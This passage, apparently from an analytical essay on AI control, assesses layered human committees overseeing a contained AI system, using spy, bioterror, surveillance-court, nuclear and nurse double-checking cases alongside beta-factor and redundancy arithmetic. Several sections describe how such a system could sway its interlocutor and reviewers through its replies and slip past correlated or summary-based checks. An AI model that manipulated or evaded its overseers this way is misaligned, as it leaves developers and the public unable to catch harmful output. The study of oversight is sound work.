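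The popular story that the FBI asked Hanssen to find a spy who was really himself needs better support than the Inspector General's public summary provides. In the usual version, his analytical unit had to study known and rumoured Soviet penetrations of the FBI after he returned to the unit in 1987. The summary describes no such assignment for Hanssen. It does describe a two-year study of old allegations that FBI employees had spied, but the team worked through them in date order, had reached only the 1960s by late 1988, and gave up the following summer. Hanssen certainly gave Moscow a comprehensive review of Soviet penetration of US intelligence, so he had access to the hunt and betrayed it.

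His time as an official overseer is better documented. In 1990 he joined the FBI's inspection staff, which visited field offices and rated their performance, and he passed some of the inspection reports to the KGB. In 1999, on the FBI's computer system, he also came across the ongoing search for the spy, and within a day he learned the name of the innocent CIA suspect.

None of the tiers of supervision caught Hanssen. In late 2000 the FBI obtained material from a Russian source that pointed to him, and it arrested him in February 2001. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General made 21 recommendations, including a permanent unit to investigate whether the FBI has been penetrated, yearly financial disclosure, and computer audits that flag improper searches as they happen. By 2003 the bureau had introduced random lie-detector tests, but it declined to improve security on its old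 computer system because a replacement was due that December. It abandoned the replacement in 2005. The arrest of another former FBI analyst delayed the Inspector General's follow-up review, which eventually found better system security but incomplete reforms, according to Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007).

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Years later the main suspect was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland. As one of the experts helping the FBI, he had examined powder from one of the letters, advised investigators about anthrax, and suggested colleagues they might suspect.

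The laboratory had several tiers of supervision. Electronic locks recorded who entered the sealed suites and when, supervisors oversaw the scientists' work, and the Army decided who was fit to have access. But in 2001 a scientist could work in a suite alone at night, and the locks couldn't show whether anyone had carried spores out. A panel made up mainly of psychiatric experts concluded in 2011 that Ivins's medical history should have kept him from such work. The Army could have obtained his medical records, but nobody had asked for them.

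The FBI began its oversight only after the attacks, and it depended on people it might have to investigate. In 2002 it asked laboratories for samples of their anthrax to compare with the anthrax in the letters. Ivins submitted one sample in February, which the FBI rejected because he hadn't prepared it as instructed, and another in April. The April sample lacked the genetic variants that scientists later found in the letters. An outside laboratory had kept a duplicate of the February sample, which did contain them. Prosecutors thought Ivins had tried to mislead them in April. His defenders pointed to confusion over the instructions and chance differences between samples.

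For several years the best-known person of interest was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory and had access to the same strain of anthrax. FBI scientists then traced the anthrax in the letters to a flask that Ivins had created and maintained. The FBI excluded Hatfill because he had never had access to the rooms where the flask was kept. The Justice Department concluded in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) that Ivins had mailed the letters and acted alone. It cited the flask, his unusual night hours in the laboratory, his fears for his vaccine work and his behaviour during the investigation. No court tested this evidence, because Ivins had taken his own life in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

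In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel weakened part of the case against Ivins. The Justice Department had said the flask was conclusively the parent of the spores in the letters. The panel found the genetic evidence consistent with that, but concluded that science alone couldn't definitively establish where the spores came from. The government also relied on other evidence, so this finding doesn't clear Ivins. But many people had access to the flask, and the argument that only he could have done it depends on how well investigators ruled out the others.

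Oversight failed whether or not Ivins was guilty. If he was, the laboratory missed him and the FBI took scientific advice from the man it was looking for. If he was innocent, investigators pursued the wrong man twice and the culprit may still be free. The FBI could hardly have avoided the conflict of interest altogether, since the few people who understood the material also had the best opportunity to misuse it. But it could have relied less on any one of them by having laboratories take samples under outside supervision.

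The Army later introduced reliability screening for people who work with dangerous germs, similar to the screening used in the nuclear program. A 2009 count at the laboratory found more than 9,000 vials that were not listed in its database. Federal rules now require institutions to assess people's suitability before giving them access to the most dangerous germs and to keep assessing them afterwards.

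### A court that reads what the FBI writes

In 2003, after the Hanssen case, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General also recommended changes for a different overseer, the department's own lawyers. It wanted them to do more to ensure that applications for secret surveillance were accurate, and to have direct access to the agent and the underlying source material. Sixteen years later, the same office found serious inaccuracies in some of these applications.

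The applications go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978. It decides whether the government may secretly wiretap or search people in the United States suspected of acting for a foreign power. Its judges are independent and can refuse any application, but in most cases they hear only from the government. The targets are the people most likely to spot a false statement in an application, and they rarely learn of the surveillance.

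Several people check an application before a judge reads it. An FBI agent must keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement, a rule the FBI adopted in 2001 after the government had admitted errors in some 75 applications. A supervisor compares the application with the file. FBI and Justice Department lawyers then review the draft, and senior officials approve it. These lawyers and officials generally worked from the application and what the agent told them.

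In December 2019 the Inspector General reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The report identified 17 significant errors or omissions, seven of them in the first application. Agents had left out facts that weakened their case, including Page's earlier relationship with the CIA as an approved contact. An FBI lawyer altered an email about that relationship and later pleaded guilty. The Inspector General found no evidence that the agents intended to mislead the court, but received no satisfactory explanation for the errors.

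The office then examined 29 other applications to see whether the Page case was unusual. In March 2020 it reported that the FBI couldn't produce the supporting file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or statements without adequate support, about 20 per application on average and about 65 in the worst. Earlier internal reviews had already found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications, but FBI headquarters hadn't looked for patterns in the results. Field offices had also known in advance which applications the reviewers would examine, so they could assemble missing documents, which a covert test would have prevented.

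The final audit, in September 2021, counted more than 400 failures to follow the supporting-file rule in the 29 applications. By then the government had told the court about 209 errors in those applications, including four it classed as material, meaning they could have affected the court's decision. The audit also found that supporting files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications since 2015.

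On those figures, only about 2% of the 209 errors mattered, and many of the rest were minor, such as a wrong date. But the government judged for itself which errors mattered. A supporting file also helps a reviewer find unsupported statements much more than omissions, since a reviewer who checks every sentence against a document may never learn what the agent left out. The Page applications had omissions of this more serious kind.

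The court rebuked the FBI in December 2019 and ordered it to explain how it would improve. The bureau now requires agents to confirm that they have given the department's lawyers any information that might undercut an application. The department has added reviews that look for omissions as well as inaccuracies. These reforms give the overseers better information, but the judges still mostly read what the government sends them.

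### How much credit the long records deserve

These four cases come from official inquiries, which governments seldom hold when a system has worked. The United States has had nuclear weapons since 1945, at one time more than 30,000, and none has detonated by accident or without authority. There is also no known case of theft. The Minot incident damaged only public confidence and some careers.

Layered supervision deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the weapons also have locks and safety devices and the military has been lucky. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps towards detonation. The record is also too short to show that the risk is very low. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same each year and independent between years, about 80 years without one would rule out,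 with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above roughly 3.7%. A much lower chance is plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from how the system works.

Prevented incidents are even harder to count. Nobody can tell how many of the people commanders removed from nuclear duties would have caused harm, or how many others behaved well because they expected somebody to check. Hanssen provided rare direct evidence about deterrence. He told interviewers that if he had thought the risk of detection very great, he "would never have done it", and he named financial disclosure as the measure most likely to have deterred him. A convicted spy has reasons to blame lax security, so his statements are weak evidence. But he broke off contact with Moscow in December 1991, when he knew that a new search for spies was beginning, and the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General doubted his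 claim that he stopped out of guilt.

That would be a reason to add overseers if potential wrongdoers believed the overseers were looking. Hanssen went back to spying in 1999 after reading that investigators suspected someone else. A committee that everyone knows is inattentive probably deters very little.

### What carries over to the model case

If the second committee in the model case relied on the first committee's summaries, it would be in much the same position as the surveillance court. Its right to call for any transcript would prevent this only if it chose the transcripts itself and gave no notice. FBI computers recorded Hanssen's searches for years, but nobody used the records, and a complete set of transcripts could go unread in the same way.

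The first committee is more likely to resemble the crews at Minot. After several hundred uneventful sessions, its members would expect the next one to be uneventful too, and having a second committee behind them would give them another reason to relax. If the developer asked the interlocutor to help interpret a suspicious reply, it would also have the same problem the FBI had with Ivins, because the person who knew the system best would be advising on an investigation that might concern them.

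The model case has some advantages. The developer would have to screen and watch perhaps a dozen people, compared with more than 100,000 in the nuclear program. If an unreleased answer leaked, there would be very few suspects. Investigators would also have the transcripts, whereas nobody could reconstruct who had taken what from the anthrax flask.

Overseers of an AI system may not know what they are looking for. A trained crew can follow a checklist to find out whether a cruise missile has a warhead, but there is no comparable check for whether a plausible piece of advice will do harm in six months. The two-person rule requires each person to be able to recognise a wrong step, and committee members might be unable to do so when the system knows more about the subject than they do.

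The most important difference from these cases is that an AI system could influence its overseers through what it writes. It would converse with its interlocutor every working day and could adjust its words to each response. The first committee would have to read those same words to do its job, so the AI could influence its members too. The six missiles from Minot stayed as dangerous as they had been in storage, but they could not make people handle them more carelessly, and the crew at Barksdale could inspect a warhead for as long as it liked without the warhead responding. Even the KGB had a limited part in Hanssen's decision to spy. It paid him and congratulated him on a promotion, but he had approached it first and never told it his name.

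## How much each added committee can detect

To catch a violation, a committee needs four things: the full record of the session, time to read it, enough knowledge to understand it, and members who are willing to object. Suppose the first committee in the model case has each of these in 90% of sessions, independently of the others. It then has all four in only about 66% of sessions (0.9⁴), so a committee that misses only 10% of violations is good by comparison.

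Lawmakers often assume that human oversight works. Many policies let a government use an algorithm in its decisions as long as a person has some oversight or control over the outcome. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) pointed out that legislators had made this a central safeguard although nobody had thoroughly examined whether it worked. He warned that if people can't oversee the algorithm, requiring them to do so makes matters worse, because their presence reassures everyone and the algorithm gets less scrutiny. A board with two committees beneath it could easily be reassured in the same way and check less carefully.

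### How much people can review

Software companies provide the best recent evidence on what reviewers do when they run short of time. Programmers propose changes to a shared program by submitting pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in about ten months. By then AI wrote around 90% of pull requests, and there were 3.1 times as many of them but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

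| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The total amount of human review increased even though these percentages fell. In the earlier period, about 39 of every 100 pull requests got a human comment. For every 100 pull requests in that period, there were about 310 in the later one, and roughly 65 of those 310 got a human comment. There were also 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the amount of commenting per person stayed about the same. He and colleagues also found that the median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the change, but reviewers evidently had a fairly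 fixed amount of careful attention, and they handled most of the extra load with silent approvals.

The company's records don't show large amounts of bad code getting through. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging.

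He and colleagues took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warned that such measures miss many defects and reveal little about how hard the code will be to maintain. The merge rate is especially weak evidence because lenient review can also raise it. The results are also less reassuring for containment, because bad code is often discovered when the software breaks, whereas a misleading answer from an AI system may go unnoticed for a long time.

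Other studies of code review had mixed results. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merged almost nothing without review, whether a person or an AI agent had written it. Projects that skipped reviews did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes, so they seem to have been judging risk. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than pull requests from humans. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without any explicit review. So AI output doesn't always weaken review, and the load on each reviewer probably matters more than who wrote the code.

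The model case is easier to review because one interlocutor can hold only a limited number of conversations. If the system's replies average 294 words, as they did in the persuasion experiments, 100 replies a day come to about 29,000 words. A committee member reading 200 words a minute could feasibly read them in two and a half hours, though checking them would take longer. But if the system returns a program of 50,000 lines, the interlocutor may pass it on unread, and the committee will be in the same position as the software company's reviewers.

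### Proof that the overseer understood

More time won't help a committee that can't understand what it is reading. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expected the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work no expert could understand. They quoted OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who said he barely looks at raw code any more.

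Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that overseers need. Bodkin and colleagues cited a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they weren't significantly faster. The experiment was about learning, so it doesn't show how well people catch an AI's mistakes. Still, someone who reads code badly is unlikely to review it well, and a committee that used an AI to summarise its transcripts might gradually lose the ability to read them unaided.

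In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed that an AI should ask a human before taking any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The human would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits before approving it, rather than just press "OK". The AI might need to teach them the background and quiz them.

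Schulman called his own idea deeply flawed. It would slow things down, so people would press to get rid of it, and regulators might use it to stop AI from doing jobs it ought to be able to do. He was also thinking of AIs that basically do what their developers intend. A developer that doesn't trust its system needs someone else to write the quiz, because committee members who are both taught and tested by the system could get full marks on a one-sided account of the facts.

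Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which independent auditors would pick a piece of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could, and repeated failures would bring heavier penalties. Someone would have to understand each key aspect, but no single person would have to understand everything. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published scheme for advanced AI that requires people to show this understanding before they can continue, so nobody knows how well it would work.

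The first committee could require its members to explain, before they release an answer, what it would do and why they think it is safe. If they couldn't explain it, they would hold it back. This would catch answers that the members would otherwise have approved without understanding, but not flaws they had overlooked.

Asking members for an explanation may also make them more willing to object. Bodkin and colleagues cited a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. A member who has to give reasons under their own name is probably in a similar position. But accountability can also discourage objections if the committee remembers a member's false alarms and forgets the answers they wrongly let through.

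### The arithmetic of adding tiers

If three tiers each miss 10% of violations, and their misses are independent, all three will miss a given violation 0.1% of the time (0.1³). Common-cause failures, in which a single cause makes several tiers miss the same violation, make the real figure higher. The nuclear industry led research on these failures. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 reactor safety study.

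The most widely used method is the beta-factor model. It divides each tier's failures into a share β, whose cause makes every tier fail at once, and a remainder that occurs independently in each tier. If a single tier misses a violation with probability p, the probability that all n tiers miss it (for n of two or more) is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, three tiers together miss 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.05%, of violations, about twenty times as many as three independent tiers would miss.

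| Tiers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β = 0.1 | All miss, if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 2.004% |

Adding tiers shrinks only the second term of the formula. The first term, βp, stays the same, so with β = 0.2, adding more tiers can't bring the joint miss rate below 2%.

*Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025), a NASA conference paper, reports that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures in engineered systems, and that adding more than two or three identical units usually improves reliability little. Engineers following an international safety standard estimate this share, called β, for machinery by scoring a checklist about the system's design and operation. Nobody has measured β for committees overseeing an AI. It could well be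 higher than for pumps and valves, since the committees share an employer and read the same persuasive text.

A developer can gain more by improving two tiers than by adding a third. If each of two tiers missed 5% instead of 10%, with β still at 0.2, together they would miss about 1.16%. If each still missed 10% but they had less in common, so that β fell to 0.1, together they would miss 1.81%. Both rates are lower than any number of the original committees could achieve.

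### What a summary leaves out

Even these figures depend on every tier examining the session itself. In the model case, the second committee mostly reads the first committee's summaries. If the first committee misses a violation and writes the same summary it would have written for a harmless session, the second committee cannot tell the two sessions apart from the summary, however careful its members are. It would object to harmless sessions with that summary as often as to the one with the violation.

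The data-processing inequality in information theory is a general version of this result. If X is what happened in the session, Y is the transcript, and Z is a summary written from the transcript alone, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A good summary makes the important information easier to find, but it can't contain more information about the session than the transcript does.

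If the first committee overlooks 10% of violations, a second committee that reads only its summaries will miss the same 10%, and so will a third that reads summaries of those summaries. The second committee can still catch violations that the first noticed but handled badly. For example, if a summary mentions that the system asked for the committee members' names and that the first committee released the answer anyway, the second can object.

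The second committee's right to call for transcripts helps more when it reads more of them. Suppose it reads a random 5% of transcripts in full and catches 90% of the violations in them. It will find 4.5% of the violations that the first committee missed, lowering the joint miss rate only from 10% to 9.55%. Repeated violations are easier to detect. If the first committee missed the same kind of violation in 20 sessions, the second would have about a 60% chance (1 − 0.955²⁰) of finding it at least once. Reading a few transcripts can therefore reveal that the first committee has grown careless, but it is unlikely to stop an isolated dangerous answer.

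A summary can mislead without anyone lying. The software company that He and colleagues studied measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which doubled. An executive who saw only that number would not have learned that almost a third of changes no longer got any human review.

### How extra overseers can make things worse

Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra tier can be harmful, whereas in the beta-factor model it is at worst almost useless. After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this might make the sites less secure.

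One reason is what Sagan called common-mode error, in which one component's failure causes the others to fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his example of aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it might also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumed, for illustration, that 40% of engine failures destroy all the other engines. If each engine also had a 1% chance of failing on a flight, and the plane could fly on any one of them, a single-engine plane would lose all power on 1% of flights. Two engines would cut this to 0.8%, but three would raise it to 1.2%, which is worse than having one.

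An added overseer can do similar damage if it has power over the others. In the model case, the second committee can suspend members of the first, so if the system won over the second committee, the developer might also lose honest members of the first. A second committee that could only report its findings would be much less able to cause this kind of failure, but it would also be slower to stop a session that had gone wrong.

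People also try less hard when they know that others are checking too. Sagan called this social shirking. It doesn't happen with engines, which are unaware of each other. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Don Norman suspected that it contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently happened because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had helped review the spacecraft. Norman thought a smaller group might have found the fault, but the example doesn't establish that, because a hundred diligent reviewers could all miss the same fault if they trusted the same drawing.

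The harm from shirking depends on how much people slacken as others are added. In Sagan's model, a lone guard has a 75% chance of doing the job, and each additional guard lowers everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, compared this with milder versions in which each guard keeps 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness whenever a colleague joins. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job.

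| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each keeps 85% per added guard | Each keeps 95% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard does slight harm and a sixth makes the whole force useless. Under the mildest assumption, extra guards keep helping. Bunn found it implausible that a sixth guard would make the force useless, because many facilities employ large guard forces and the people who run them don't seem to think six guards are worthless. He also pointed out that no public data showed how strong the effect was. A second guard helps under all three assumptions, so shirking is a better argument against a long chain of committees than against a second committee.

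Sagan's remaining concern was that people take greater risks because they have safeguards. Farnam Street's account of the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in 1986, fits this. Managers at the company that made the booster rockets first supported postponing the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a backup seal. The cold then made both seals fail. Other explanations exist, including the sociologist Diane Vaughan's view that NASA's own procedures had taught people to accept abnormal risks. A developer with two committees might likewise let its interlocutor ask about more dangerous subjects than it would with one, and so lose the safety that the second committee had added.

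Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built these mechanisms into a computer simulation to test whether they would make security worse. Each new guard could be an infiltrator, and because the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed, infiltration became easier as the force grew. Security improved at first but fell before it reached the level officials wanted, so they hired more guards, which made the problem worse. In the simulation, shirking wasted effort and increased infiltration, while risk-taking did not reduce security by itself but left the system more vulnerable. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it can't show how large the effects are among real people.

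### What happens when nurses check each other

Hospitals have used second overseers for decades. In 2016, trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 patients. For most medicines, hospital policy required a second nurse to make an independent check, in which neither nurse could tell the other what to expect. A check is primed if one nurse says "this is 5 milligrams of morphine" before the other looks, because the second nurse may then see what they were told to expect.

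The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made a fully independent check of only 36 of these (1%), a primed check of 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none of the remaining 231. A reviewer who didn't know which doses nurses had double-checked compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. There were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others, counting departures from hospital procedure as well as wrong drugs and doses. When the analysis adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher.

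The required checks took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time and had no detectable benefit. The 36 independent checks were too few to assess. These results show how easily a rule that demands independent checks can produce checks that aren't independent, even when the policy explains the procedure step by step and almost everyone outwardly complies.

Double-checks that nurses chose to make worked better. Policy left the decision to the nurses for another 1,577 doses, and they asked a colleague to check 416. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest, and after adjustment the odds of an error were 29% lower. Nearly all of these checks were primed as well. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask, so they may have been using the second check where they felt unsure. Nurses were also more likely to ask when they weren't multitasking, which could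 account for some of the difference despite the adjustment.

In a randomised trial published in 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked through simulated medication rounds containing planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes checking independently in pairs. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs found 77.7%. Pairs took about five minutes longer on each set of medicines.

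Nurses working alone missed 33.7% of the errors, so if two nurses' misses had been independent, a pair would have missed only 11.4%. Pairs actually missed 22.3%. In the beta-factor model, these figures give a β of about 0.6, three times the value used above. This estimate is crude because it counts shirking as a common cause and ignores the uncertainty in the trial. If β were also 0.6 for the two committees in the model case, and each missed 10% of violations, together they would miss about 6.2%.

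The result also depended on experience. Nurses with at least five years in the job found 63.2% of the errors alone and 82.5% in pairs, which corresponds to a β of about 0.3. Less experienced nurses found 73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference small enough to be chance. They also showed direct signs of shirking, detecting 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Sagan's mechanism therefore occurs in at least one setting and can be strong enough to cancel the benefit of a second person.

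These are two studies of one task, and the literature as a whole is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, an earlier systematic review, found insufficient evidence that double-checking beats single-checking, partly because most studies didn't establish whether the checks were independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists the usual reasons nurses skip the check, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that the risk is low.

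### When another committee helps

A second committee is most useful when it reads the transcripts itself and records its verdict before learning what the first committee decided. Otherwise the first verdict can influence the second, just as hearing a drug's name can influence a nurse who is asked to check it. The developer could send both committees the transcript and withhold the first committee's summary until the second had finished. This would expose more people to the system's words, so it makes sense to reserve it for sessions where the answers could do serious harm.

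The committees should also differ in ways that affect what they notice. For machinery, Jones recommended using different technologies and manufacturers, keeping units apart, and avoiding shared power or control. The nearest equivalent for committees would be members with different training and employers, working in different places and using different methods. One committee might look for signs that the system was influencing the interlocutor while the other tested whether the system's technical claims were true. In the model case, the board appoints both committees, which is a form of shared control, so a board that preferred agreeable people would probably appoint them to both.

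Extra people also help where one person could cause a disaster alone. Bunn noted that a small guard force may not have enough people to keep two at every critical point. A two-member committee has the same problem if one member is often away. With more members, the developer can require that nobody releases an answer alone, even during holidays.

The voluntary checks in Sydney suggest another use for a second committee. Any member of the first committee who was unsure about an answer could send it up for a full review without persuading colleagues. The member would only need to recognise their own doubt, which is easier than proving that something is wrong. This wouldn't help with answers that nobody doubted, so the second committee would still have to select some transcripts itself.

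A third committee is harder to justify. With β = 0.2, even one that read every transcript would lower the joint miss rate only from 2.64% to 2.05%, catching about six more violations per thousand. The same people could instead join an overloaded first committee, or help the second read half the transcripts instead of a twentieth. If the first committee misses 10% of violations and the second catches 90% of those in the transcripts it reads, reading half would lower the joint miss rate from 9.55% to 5.5%.

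## The argument that every guardian needs a guardian

The calculation of how much extra committees help assumes that members miss violations only by honest mistake. But a member might see a violation and keep quiet out of loyalty or fear, for money, or because the system has won them over. The developer could appoint someone to look out for such members, but it would then need a reason to trust that person too. The regress of guardians is the argument that if every guardian needs a guardian, no number of appointments is enough.

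### The argument step by step

1. Anyone with unchecked power over something valuable may misuse it.
2. An overseer has power over something valuable.
3. So every overseer needs another overseer.
4. The supply of overseers is finite.
5. So the last overseer is unchecked, and may misuse their power.

If "may" in this argument means only that misuse is possible, the conclusion is true but mild, because it holds for every institution, including those that work well. The conclusion is alarming only if people are likely to misuse power whenever nobody checks them.

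On that stronger reading, leaving the top body unchecked can undo the oversight at every level below it. Suppose people in the model case do their jobs only when somebody checks them. Nobody checks the board, so it doesn't check the second committee. The second committee then has no reason to open any transcripts, so the first committee has no reason to read them carefully, and the interlocutor can do as they like. Now suppose one member of the second committee would do the job properly even if nobody checked. Everyone below that member then has a working overseer again, provided the board doesn't dismiss the member for being troublesome.

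The danger of an overseer's power depends on the design. A committee that can halt sessions but can't release an answer has few ways to do harm by acting. It can still do harm by failing to intervene, but only if someone below it is misbehaving or has made a mistake.

The argument also assumes that only a person can check an overseer, and that this person can't already be in the chain. Most proposed solutions reject one of these assumptions.

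### Where the slogan comes from

The argument is usually known by the Latin phrase *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, or "who will guard the guards themselves?" In *Satire 6*, a long attack on wives, the Roman poet Juvenal imagined his old friends advising a husband to lock his wife indoors. He asked in reply who would guard the guards, since the wife would plan ahead and begin her affairs with them. In a longer version of the passage, the guards take part in the wife's affairs in return for their silence, so they can't report her without exposing themselves.

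Juvenal's point was that a prisoner has every reason to corrupt the guard and plenty of opportunity. He didn't suggest adding a second guard, let alone an endless series. In the model case, his point applies less to the board than to the interlocutor and the first committee, because they are the people who regularly read what the system writes.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz described the infinite series of guardians in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He contrasted Juvenal's pessimism with a remark in Plato's *Republic*, written about five centuries before Juvenal wrote. In the *Republic*, Socrates and Glaucon are designing a city protected and ruled by a class of guardians. Socrates says that a guardian is the last person who should get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz took this to mean that a city should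 be able to trust its rulers without oversight.

In Plato's Republic, Glaucon's remark that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guardian is about drunkenness, and it rests partly on the meaning of "guardian", since someone who needs looking after isn't doing a guardian's job. Elsewhere in the dialogue, Socrates is much less trusting. He proposes that the city watch its future rulers from childhood, to see whether pain, fear, pleasure, forgetfulness or argument could make them abandon their duty to it. The guardians would own nothing beyond necessities, and anyone could enter their houses. Socrates fears that the city's armed helpers might turn on the citizens, like sheepdogs that behave like wolves. When Glaucon says that their education has surely been good enough to prevent this, Socrates refuses to affirm it.

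A developer might well want to test whether argument could make an interlocutor abandon their duty. But passing a test of a few days would be weak evidence that the same person would resist such arguments after months of conversation with a capable AI.

### Devices and people of principle

Hurwicz distinguished the moves that rules allow from everything people can actually do. Members of the first committee, for instance, could break the rules by writing a false summary, leaking a transcript or approving answers they haven't read. Some economists regard a set of rules as self-enforcing if it produces a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Hurwicz rejected this view because the usual argument considers only the allowed moves. For him, enforcement succeeds when the real consequences make breaking the rules less attractive than keeping them.

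A device or physical barrier can sometimes hold people to a rule without a human guard. Hurwicz mentioned car parks with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit, and tribes that punished people by leaving them on an island too far from shore to swim back. For a contained AI, a device could end each session after an hour or copy every message to a log that nobody can erase.

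A physical safeguard works only if the developer can state its rule precisely in advance and nobody can alter the device unseen. Someone still has to build and install it, but several people can inspect the finished device together, which is easier than watching a person's conduct for years. Hurwicz thought physical safeguards were perhaps the least important solution. For an AI system, they leave the hardest judgement to people, because a timer can end a conversation but can't tell whether advice is harmful.

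Hurwicz gave more weight to people he called intervenors, whose ethical standards rule out corrupt behaviour. He thought such people exist, though they are perhaps rare, and that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. If he was right, not everyone is likely to misuse unchecked power. An intervenor also needs the means to discourage misconduct by others, such as authority, money or public respect.

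The model case would need at least one intervenor who could see what was happening and act on it. An honest interlocutor can refuse to misuse the channel but has no authority over the committees. An honest member of the second committee can call for transcripts and question the first committee, but the board can remove that member. An honest board member might be outvoted. Protection from dismissal would make any of these people more useful, but it would also protect a dishonest person in the same post.

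An intervenor who wants to protect the public might still release a harmful answer because the system has persuaded them that it will help. Hurwicz was discussing people who knew the rules and might break them, so his answer addresses corruption much better than honest error.

### Overseers who gain by doing the job

Hurwicz argued that self-interest can keep officials honest even without intervenors. Suppose the officials who enforce a law are corrupt, and so are their elected supervisors. Voters who suffer from the corruption can vote the supervisors out, which gives the supervisors a reason to control the officials below them. Voters are the top tier of guardians, but they are also subject to the law that the lowest officials enforce. The chain can end with them because bad enforcement harms them, so they need no further guardian to motivate them.

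The model case has no such electorate. The owners who appoint the board may be able to dismiss it, but they don't see the transcripts, and they mostly risk losing money. The public could suffer much more from a dangerous release but has no vote. This solution would work only if the people at risk could learn about misconduct and remove those responsible. Elections also come after the damage, which is a serious limitation if a single release could do irreversible harm.

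Career ambition is another possible motive. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who did the same with their own supervisors. Senior judicial officials, who were not elected, set up a sting operation that led to arrests and prosecutions. The case advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption. They may also have been people of principle, but Hurwicz's point was that self-interest was enough to make them stop the chain of dishonest guardians.

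A member of the second committee who exposed misconduct in the first would probably harm their own career prospects. The board appointed both committees, so the scandal would embarrass the people who decide on promotions. The reward would have to come from someone else, such as a regulator or a future employer who valued the member's record. The member would also need convincing evidence and protection from retaliation. Even then, an ambitious member could gain from a false accusation that looked convincing, so the developer would also need a fair way to examine accusations.

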